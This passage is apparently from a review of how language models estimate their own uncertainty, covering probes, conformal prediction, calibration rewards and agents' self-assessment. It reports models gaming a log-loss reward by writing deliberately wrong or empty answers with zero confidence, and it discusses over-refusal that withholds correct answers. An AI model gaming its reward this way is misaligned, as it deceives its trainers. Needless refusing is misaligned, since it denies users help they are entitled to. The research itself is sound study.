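Most tests of these methods use questions with one right answer. Tomov and colleagues also tested questions with several right answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers by counting how often each one appeared in Wikipedia with the question's keywords. They then measured how often each method correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, except for the ensemble, which combines it with two other models.

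| Method | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA) | Several right answers (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

All three methods fell close to chance. The results depend on the assumption that a well-informed model should give each answer in proportion to how often it appears in text. That is debatable, since a drug isn't twice as likely to be the right answer just because Wikipedia mentions it twice as often.

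Goloburda and colleagues avoided this assumption by checking only whether the model responded correctly. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. Each set had one question with a single right answer, one with several right answers, and one too vague to answer, for which the correct response was to ask for clarification. They tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. They scored each method by how much rejecting the answers it rated most uncertain improved the quality of the remaining answers, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1.

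Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with a single right answer, but 0.425 when all three types of question were mixed. Every other method also did worse on the mixture, including asking the model to state its confidence, which fell from 0.611 to 0.319.

The two added types of question caused opposite errors. If a question has N equally good answers, a well-informed model may seem ignorant because it gives each one a probability of only 1/N. The models almost never asked for clarification of vague questions. They often seemed to know the answer because they chose one interpretation and answered it consistently.

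*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, for every model and dataset tested, uncertainty scores predicted errors better when combined with information about whether the question was ambiguous. However, the method needs training questions that someone has already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

### Probes of activations

A probe looks for signs of a coming error in the activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six open-weight models just after each had read a question and before it wrote anything. They then checked whether the model's answer was right. They averaged the activations for the questions answered correctly and for those answered incorrectly, and subtracted one average from the other:

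$$w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here h is the list of activations for a new question, and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means the activations resemble those that came before right answers.

Although trained only on trivia, this probe also predicted whether the models would correctly answer questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. Its AUROC was higher than those of the models' stated confidence and of classifiers that saw only a separate model's numerical summary of each question. The margin over the best of these was 5 to 18 points on cities, 10 to 22 on birth years and 4 to 15 on medals. The activations therefore held information about likely errors that the models' stated confidence did not express.

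Comparing the probe with classifiers that saw only the question also helps separate self-knowledge from question difficulty. One of these classifiers slightly outperformed the probe on new trivia questions but did worse on the other topics. The probe therefore relied on something that carried over between topics better than the content of the question did. This doesn't prove that the signal is specific to the model, because the activations may represent difficulty in a more general way.

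Such a probe worked well when trained on only 160 labelled questions, and with 2,560 it matched a probe trained on the full set of more than 48,000. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the probe trained on trivia stayed near chance even with more examples. It did predict success on plain sums, so the difficulty seems to lie in problems that take several steps.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for such failures. It found that the activation directions separating right from wrong answers are nearly at right angles for different kinds of task. A probe trained on one kind of task therefore picks up almost nothing about correctness on another.

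Probes can do well on complex tasks when trained on the same kind of task. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe read the model's activations before the model wrote any code and predicted whether the code would pass its tests. Its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based on prompt length.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had models judge whether programs were correct, and tried to predict when those verdicts were right. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* tests what happens to these predictions when the programming language or the type of task changes. One of their methods first finds the part of the activations that controls the verdict. It copies that part from one program's activations into another's and checks whether the verdict changes to match.

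A probe of this part had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the model's output probability when training and test programs were in the same language. The advantage was still 0.09 when the language changed. But this was true for only one of the two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B. When the researchers switched between algorithm puzzles and practical programming tasks, none of the methods reliably predicted whether the verdicts were correct.

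Predictions of whether the program itself was correct transferred better between the two types of task, but largely because the methods identified problems that the model tended to fail. They were much worse at picking the best of several attempts at the same problem. Trained agents' predictions of their own failures have the same limitation.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single confidence. The developer chooses how often the set may miss the right answer. Suppose the developer allows 10% errors and has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The procedure is:

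1. For each of the 99 questions, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gives the right answer. A high score means that the model gave it little probability.
2. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
3. For a new question, calculate 1 minus the probability of each option, and keep every option whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.8, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 20%. A question whose options have probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% gets a set of one answer, while a question with 45%, 40% and 15% gets a set of two.

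In general, with n examples and an allowed error rate α, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The guarantee is:

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer})\geq 1-\alpha$$

If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of taking one of the 90 lowest places, which puts it no higher than the cutoff. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor model will produce large, uninformative sets.

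The 90% guarantee is an average over questions, so it doesn't apply to each one. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 99% of the time, while the sets for the other 20%, which are hard, contain it only 54% of the time. The average is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90, so the guarantee holds even though the sets for hard questions miss the right answer almost half the time. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the true rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

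The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. If the share of hard questions rises from 20% to 50%, the sets in this example contain the right answer only 77% of the time, and the procedure doesn't detect the change. Free-text answers are also difficult because there is no fixed list of options. A developer can build the set from sampled answers, but if none of them is right, the set can't contain the right answer.

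### Cost, access and unfamiliar data

These methods suit different users, because some need only a model's text and others need access to its internals.

| Method | Access needed | Labelled examples | Added cost per answer | On unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Output scores | Some, to choose T | Almost none | The chosen T may no longer fit |
| Ensemble | Probabilities from several models | None beyond training | One run for each extra model | Disagreement can warn of a change, unless the models share an error |
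| Semantic entropy | Text | None | Several more answers, plus grouping | Has no fitted part that can go out of date, but misses consistent errors |
| Probe | Activations | A few hundred or more | Almost none | Can fall to chance |
| Conformal prediction | A confidence score | Some, to set the cutoff | Almost none | The guarantee no longer holds |

Before large language models became common, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested classifiers on data increasingly unlike their training data, such as images with more and more distortion. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), they reported that calibration got worse for every method. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but lost much of its advantage as the distortion increased, while ensembles held up best overall.

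For language models, Farquhar and colleagues found a similar weakness in a classifier trained on a model's final activations. Its AUROC averaged 0.687, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy, and it performed worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets.

Methods that use more computation aren't always more accurate. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods based on sampling and meaning needed 6 to 11 times as much computation as a single answer, yet scores based on token probabilities had the highest AUROC. For models that process audio, however, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy generally beat token-level scores. Developers therefore have to compare methods on their own model and task.

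### Reasoning models

Repeated sampling requires especially large amounts of computation for reasoning models, because each answer needs a long chain of reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested how many samples are worthwhile. They gave three mid-sized open-weight models 17 sets of questions and measured both the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer and the average confidence that the model stated in that answer. They also averaged these two measures.

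Suppose two samples give the same answer, with 90% and 80% confidence. Agreement is 100% and average confidence is 85%, so the combined score is 92.5%. The table shows the AUROC of each signal.

| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
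| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, combining both signals from two samples worked better than using either signal alone from eight samples. This was also true for 14 of the 17 individual question sets. The differences were small in the three exceptions, which were law, graduate-level science and a small set of competition math problems.

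With two samples, agreement alone is a weak signal because it only shows whether the answers match. Stated confidence can rank the questions within the matching and non-matching groups, which may explain why the combination works so well. For these models, measuring agreement is more useful as an addition to asking the model than as a replacement for it.

### Agents

Most research on uncertainty in language models still uses single questions, as Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*. When an agent works on a task, the number of steps it has taken provides a simple signal that single questions lack. Another paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), compared this signal with the agents' own estimates of success.

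In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at simulated household tasks, with up to 50 steps each, and succeeded in 51% of them. At every step it estimated its chance of success.

| Estimate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.209 | 0.533 |
| Stated chance after recalibration | 0.008 | 0.549 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.021 | 0.755 |

The step count did much better than the agent's own estimates because successful attempts usually ended early, while failing ones continued toward the limit. Recalibrating with isotonic regression, which adjusts the confidence values without reversing their order, removed nearly all of the average calibration error but hardly improved discrimination.

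Average calibration error can also hide errors that change during a task. The agent was underconfident by 12 percentage points over the first ten steps and overconfident by 42 points over the last ten. In a separate test on research questions with Qwen2.5-32B, recalibration lowered the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the overconfidence at late steps, so a supervisor deciding whether to stop a long attempt would still get misleading estimates.

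Multiplying an agent's chances of success at each step gives its overall chance of success only if errors at different steps are independent. In the household tasks, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all of them would be correct, but the actual rate was 62%. Errors tended to occur in the same attempts, which left more attempts without any.

Step counts are not always useful. When Lin and colleagues gave the research questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, it needed only 2.7 steps on average, and the step count had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance. The model's stated estimates ranked its attempts significantly better, but they were much too high. Gemini answered 72% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-32B answered 66%, yet Gemini's calibration error was about twice as large.

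The weakest agent in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUROC of 0.293 on the household tasks, so its estimates tended to be higher when it failed. Recalibration reduced its calibration error to 0.000, but only by replacing its estimates with nearly the same low probability at every step.

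## Training and prompting models to judge themselves better

Recalibration and sampling correct a model's confidence from outside, without changing the confidence the model outputs. Developers can also train the model to output the probability that its answer is right. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards don't teach this, because they don't depend on the confidence it outputs.

### A reward for accurate confidence

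Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made confidence part of the reward. Their model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

With 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. With 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

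If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is:

$$E[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores best by stating the true chance. Its average score is then p², which increases with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, while one with a 40% chance scores 0.16.

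Squaring the gap between confidence and outcome is essential because, if the penalty were the gap itself, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by claiming 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two earlier training methods also lacked a proper scoring rule, so they didn't necessarily encourage calibration.

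This reward gives a model less incentive to improve on its hardest questions, which might lower its accuracy somewhat. Under the ordinary reward, raising the chance of success by 10 percentage points always adds 0.10. Under this one, going from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

### Why log loss fails in the same role

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer the best choice. If it replaces the squared penalty, an honest attempt earns on average:

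$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At p = 0.3, the expected reward is 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.25, or about −0.31. A model that writes an answer certain to be wrong and gives it zero confidence earns exactly 0, because it predicted its failure perfectly. Giving up earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. A larger bonus for right answers would lower that threshold, but never to zero, because the log penalty has no upper limit. Under the squared penalty, giving up also earns 0, but an honest attempt earns p² on average, which is never negative.

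Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with log loss did this nearly every time, so it had perfect calibration but zero accuracy. The model trained with the squared penalty was right 34% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

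Training with log loss did not cause such a collapse on ordinary questions, and accuracy was only about 3 points lower than with the squared penalty. But when the researchers rewarded calibration but not correct answers, the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### Results inside and outside the training topics

For the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. In a separate run, they trained it on 15,000 math problems. They tested each version on its training topic and on five or six other question sets, including trivia and graduate-level science.

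| Training | Right, same topic | ECE | AUROC | Right, other topics | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Math, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
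| Math, calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on the training topics by less than 1 point. It also improved discrimination, which the ordinary reward had reduced to chance. After ordinary training, the model gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%.

On HotpotQA, the gain in calibration is more impressive than the gain in how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 a model would get by stating 62% for every answer. On other topics, its calibration error was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

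The written analysis of uncertainty improved calibration less than the reward did. Asking the conventionally trained model for such an analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the replies of the model trained with that reward raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

Before the reinforcement learning in the math run, the researchers also tried showing the model 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. Its AUROC on math rose to 0.78, but its accuracy on other topics fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

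### Training on the confidence number alone

Reinforcement learning is expensive because the model has to generate many full solutions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used a cheaper method. After the model has answered, the program reads the probability r that it assigns to each possible confidence number from 0 to N, where N is 100 or 9. The training loss is:

$$L=\sum_{i=0}^{N} r_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

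Suppose an answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to state 90% or 10% confidence in it. The loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, and training reduces it by moving probability toward 10%. Over many questions, the loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Training needs one answer to each of 2,000 questions and takes about four minutes on four graphics processors.

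The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA. The table gives averages over four other question sets, which cover math, trivia, common misconceptions and multi-step problems.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

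Discrimination improved for all three models, though it remained modest. Accuracy usually fell slightly. Llama's dropped from 36% to 33% on HotpotQA and from 71% to 67% on StrategyQA, the multi-step problem set.

More accurate confidence estimates are useful when a cheap model can pass difficult questions to an expensive one. Li and colleagues sent Llama's least confident answers to GPT-4o for revision. With the same number of revisions, selecting answers by the trained version's confidence gave up to 9.3% higher accuracy on HotpotQA than selecting them by the original's.

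### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and a reward based on the answer alone will then teach it to be confident. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state a second confidence, r, for its reasoning. They start from the reward of Damani and colleagues and subtract a further penalty:

$$\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}a\,(q-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ b\,r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

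The weights a and b control how much the second confidence matters. The model loses reward for a gap between its two confidences when the answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning when the answer is wrong.

With these penalties, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. Suppose both weights are 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being correct. Stating 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning gives an average reward of 0.20, while stating 50% for the answer gives at most 0.19. The model therefore gets the most reward by understating its chance of being correct, which will look like better calibration if the model starts out overconfident.

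Lee and Lee trained models on math problems and compared their method with the earlier one. These are the results on six sets of questions outside math:

| Model | Training | Right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 43.5% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| | Ordinary reward | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Calibration reward | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
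| | Ordinary reward | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | Calibration reward | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Both methods cut Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error by more than half by teaching it to state lower confidence, but its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones stayed barely above chance. Its Brier score after RL-ARC was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating its average accuracy, 47%, for every answer, although it would have needed to know that average to do so. Qwen3-8B could already tell its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, and RL-ARC improved this slightly.

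In math, Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.83 with RL-ARC, compared with 0.76 with the earlier reward. RL-ARC also lowered accuracy less. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the earlier reward lowered math accuracy by 7 points relative to ordinary training, while RL-ARC lowered it by 3.

### Several answers with probabilities

A single confidence score doesn't suit questions with more than one good answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends the calibration reward to a list of three answers, each with its own probability. The model earns a point for each right answer and loses points equal to the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes. In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30% for a patient who has a fever and is coughing up blood.

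The researchers compared Qwen3-8B trained in this way with a version trained to give one answer, which they sampled three times. On medical diagnosis, the new training raised the average number of correct diagnoses among the three from 0.65 to 0.77, but the first one was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Both versions had well-calibrated confidence in their top diagnosis. On short programming tasks, the new training improved every measure. The share of first programs that worked rose from 27% to 48%, and their calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37.

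Training the model to give three answers instead of one made calibration worse on HotpotQA questions with missing evidence. The model tended to give its three answers probabilities that added up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. The calibration error for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. The reward penalizes this overconfidence, but the model rarely tried lower totals during training, so it had little chance to learn that they earn a higher reward.

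### Asking before and apart from the answer

Prompts can change a model's stated confidence without any training. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed models ten multiple-choice questions and asked how many they could answer correctly, and asked for the answers in a separate prompt. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level.

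The fairest comparison is with a prompt that asked for ten answers and the estimated score together. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, separating the two requests reduced the calibration error from 25 to 14 points for Llama 3 70B, from 39 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 18 to 13 for GPT-4o. (The paper's table of results gives the averages for Claude and GPT-4o in each other's place.)

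Most of the improvement came on expert questions, where the models had been very overconfident. On easy questions, the method could make calibration worse. Llama answered 90% of the college biology questions correctly under both prompts, but its calibration error rose from 5 to 17 points when it gave the estimate separately. Claude's rose from 8 to 17. For these two models, the method mostly lowered confidence that hardly varied with difficulty. GPT-4o's estimates became more sensitive to difficulty, but were still less sensitive than people's estimates in an earlier psychology study.

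A single estimate for ten questions also can't show which answers to doubt. When Li and colleagues had the untrained Llama 3.1 8B state its confidence before each answer, in the same reply, its average calibration error rose from 0.28 to 0.34. The benefit Xu and colleagues found may therefore depend on using a separate prompt or asking about a group of questions.

Personas had a large effect on the models' confidence but little effect on their accuracy. All three models predicted higher scores when told to act as an expert in the subject than when told to act as a layman. Llama and Claude also predicted lower scores when playing a woman than when playing a man, while GPT-4o's estimates varied much less. Stated confidence therefore partly reflects how the training text portrays the kind of person the model is imitating.

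### Ratings of effort and ability

Asking models to rate something other than their confidence may work better. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models complete 38 tasks, from chess puzzles to moral judgments, and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales. The scales included confidence, the effort a task took, the model's ability, and feelings such as pleasantness. The researchers counted a high effort rating as a prediction of failure. They treated the ratings purely as signals and did not claim that models feel effort.

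Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted success better than confidence did, while ratings of feelings added little. On the harder tasks, each model's best scale beat confidence by 7 to 9 AUROC points on average. This gap is somewhat inflated, because the best of six alternatives will often beat confidence partly by luck. But effort was most often the best scale, and for all the models it provided information that confidence did not.

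Effort worked best on tasks that require reasoning. Confidence and ability were more informative for recalling facts, presumably because a model can retrieve a wrong fact as easily as a right one. The advantage over confidence also shrinks with better prompts. For GPT-5.2 mini, ability had an AUROC of 0.89, and confidence matched it when the model first listed its four best guesses.

### New tasks and long agent work

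Training on one kind of question can improve self-assessment on others, but how much depends on the training material. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.68 on other topics after training on HotpotQA, where missing paragraphs left the model with incomplete evidence. After training on math, it had 0.60. Lee and Lee repeated the math training with different test sets and got 0.54. With Li and colleagues' method, Llama showed a similar difference on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.68 after training on HotpotQA and 0.60 after training on grade-school math.

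A separate network that judges another model's answers seems to adapt less well to a change of topic. In Lee and Lee's study, such a judge matched RL-ARC on math for Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.83, but its AUROC dropped to 0.57 on other topics, compared with 0.69 for the RL-ARC model.

On long tasks, much of the improvement in calibration can come from learning that success is rare. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports on a 7-billion-parameter agent that learned to estimate its chance of success while playing text-based games. Before training, its average confidence was 48%, but only 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Training with calibration rewards lowered its average confidence to between 8% and 16%, and that drop alone removes most of the calibration error.

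Discrimination improved too, but less. The AUROC of estimates from the first few steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward. A control that rewarded only the correct format raised it by 0.02, which was not significant. The agents got no better at choosing which whole tasks to attempt. The bug-finding prompt for coding agents also lowered estimates but did not clearly improve discrimination.

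### The cost of declining too often

Some developers reward the model directly for saying "I don't know". In the version Damani and colleagues tested, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0. The model scores best by declining whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. If that chance is 40% on each of 100 questions, it earns 50 points by declining them all and an average of 40 by answering them. Declining them all spares the user about 60 wrong answers but also withholds about 40 right ones.

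That is a good trade for drug doses but a bad one for a programmer who can test each suggestion and discard the failures. A model that always gives its best answer and states its confidence leaves this choice to the user, who can ignore answers below 30% confidence in one case and below 95% in another. The calibration reward encourages this behavior, because an honest attempt never has a lower expected reward than giving up.

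Rewarding refusals may also slow learning, since a model that stops attempting hard questions gets no practice on them. Damani and colleagues raise this concern, but their result doesn't show such a slowdown. When told never to decline, their model trained with this reward got 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions right, the same as the model trained for calibration. But its stated confidence was much less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.31, because it only had to learn whether its chance of being right was above or below one half.

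Methods that lower every estimate can also cause needless refusals. In the test of separate prompts, GPT-4o predicted that it would get 25% of a set of obscure factual questions right, and it got 36%. If it had declined every question with an estimate below a fixed cutoff, it would have withheld some answers worth giving.

Without special training, some models have the opposite problem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline difficult questions, in some cases after reflecting on their confidence or the effort required. They scored the decisions with F1, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of its would-be errors that it declined. A perfect score is 1.

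| Model | No reflection | Reflection on confidence | Reflection on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Reflection helped Claude and DeepSeek considerably. Gemini's ratings also became more informative when it reflected on effort, but it hardly ever acted on them. Accurate estimates therefore don't guarantee sensible decisions, and developers may have to train estimation and decision-making separately.

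### Introspection or a sense of difficulty

A model that gives more accurate confidence may be using its internal states, or it may have only learned which questions are hard, which another model could learn too. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to rate the answers of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Llama's ratings had an average AUROC of 0.63 over five question sets, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. About three quarters of that advantage came from StrategyQA, and Llama was ahead by less than 0.02 on each of the other four sets. Any access GPT-4o had to its own states therefore gave it no visible benefit. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because only Llama had been trained on GPT-4o's successes and failures.

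The same researchers also had their trained Llama state its confidence before answering. Its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.67 when it answered first. Most of the information it had learned to use was therefore available from the question alone, as we would expect if it were judging the question's difficulty. But the question also triggers internal processing specific to the model, so this result doesn't rule out introspection.

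Damani and colleagues trained a classifier of the same size to judge answers from the conventionally trained model. Its AUROC was slightly lower than that of the model trained to judge itself on HotpotQA (0.66 versus 0.69) and higher on math (0.78 versus 0.67). The self-judging model did better on unfamiliar topics in both cases. Damani and colleagues suggest that using one network to answer and to judge lets the confidence estimate draw on the representations that produced the answer. That would be a form of access to internal states, but the comparison can't establish it because the classifier and the self-judging model were judging different models' answers.

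Self-rated effort provides some evidence that models have information about themselves. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, which a fixed idea of each task's difficulty would not explain. The ratings still predicted success after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for prompt length, response length and outside ratings of difficulty. They call this evidence preliminary because a model could also have learned from experience which tasks are hard for it in particular. A stricter test would repeat Kadavath and colleagues' comparison with models trained in these ways, using only questions that only one of two similar models gets right.

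## Whether poor self-assessment blocks general intelligence

The argument that poor self-assessment rules out general intelligence has four steps:

1. A generally intelligent system must be able to handle unfamiliar problems.
2. To handle them, it must notice its own errors and the gaps in its knowledge.
3. Neural networks do this poorly.
4. Neural networks therefore fall short of general intelligence.

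The evidence for step 3 is strong but uneven. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores when it rebuilt software. Step 2 is more doubtful because it assumes the network has to find its errors by itself.

The conclusion can also mean three different things. Some people count self-assessment as part of what "general intelligence" means, so a system without it fails by definition. Others mean that, in practice, undetected errors ruin long tasks, a problem that better training or outside checks could solve. The strongest claim is that the architecture of neural networks sets a limit that no training can remove.

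### Self-assessment as part of the definition

Early definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differed on whether it requires self-knowledge. As Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can reason with general knowledge. He did not mention self-knowledge, but a book that adopted the term in 2007 also required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding". A model with poor self-assessment could therefore meet Gubrud's definition but not the book's.

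Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. They hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten probably can't do some real-world tasks that most people can. They don't test this hypothesis, and being unable to do some tasks is a milder consequence than being unable to reach general intelligence.

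Under the framework, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school takes the same tests as the system, and the system's score is the percentage of them that it outperforms. People are overconfident too, so a system could be overconfident and still beat the median person at metacognition. In the study by Cash and colleagues, chatbots' estimates of their own scores were often more accurate than the typical person's.

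The framework also measures what a system can do, not how it does it. A model that has learned which questions it tends to get wrong would get the same credit as one that inspects its own activations, so the disputed evidence for introspection doesn't affect the assessment. Because Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate whole systems, including their built-in tools, a model that automatically tests its code before reporting success would get credit for the tests. They acknowledge the drawback that intelligence then depends on the software around the model, as if a calculator made its owner more intelligent. People in the comparison group should have the same access to external tools.

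Few good tests of metacognition existed when DeepMind published the framework in March 2026. In the announcement, Burnell and Kelly (2026) listed metacognition among the five abilities that most needed new tests and offered $200,000 in prizes for such tests.

In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that people handle problems no standard method can solve partly by recognizing the limits of their knowledge, considering other viewpoints and choosing an approach that suits the situation. They think AI systems are particularly weak at this kind of metacognition, and that improving it would make them more reliable in unfamiliar situations and easier to cooperate with. That is a reason to care about metacognition however general intelligence is defined. It supports step 2 of the argument, but it doesn't show that machines must handle hard problems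 the way people do.

Steyvers and Peters connect metacognition with learning. People decide what to study partly by sensing what they don't know, and some learning algorithms choose their own training examples in a similar way. Suppose a model can already solve 900 of 1,000 practice problems. If it picks problems at random, about nine tenths of its practice will be on problems it can already solve, but if it can recognize the other 100, it can practice only on those. A developer with an answer key could also find those 100 problems, so the model's own judgment matters most where there is no answer key.

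Steyvers and Peters also point out that apparent overconfidence can be the best policy, depending on the rewards. An agent that can retry a failed task without penalty loses little by being too optimistic.

### Errors in long tasks

The case for a practical bottleneck starts with arithmetic. If a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only 37% of the time. If it catches and fixes 90% of its errors, its success rate rises to 90%. With an error rate e per step, a share c of errors caught, and n steps, the chance of success is:

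$$P=\bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

| Error rate per step | Share of errors caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 90% | 37% |
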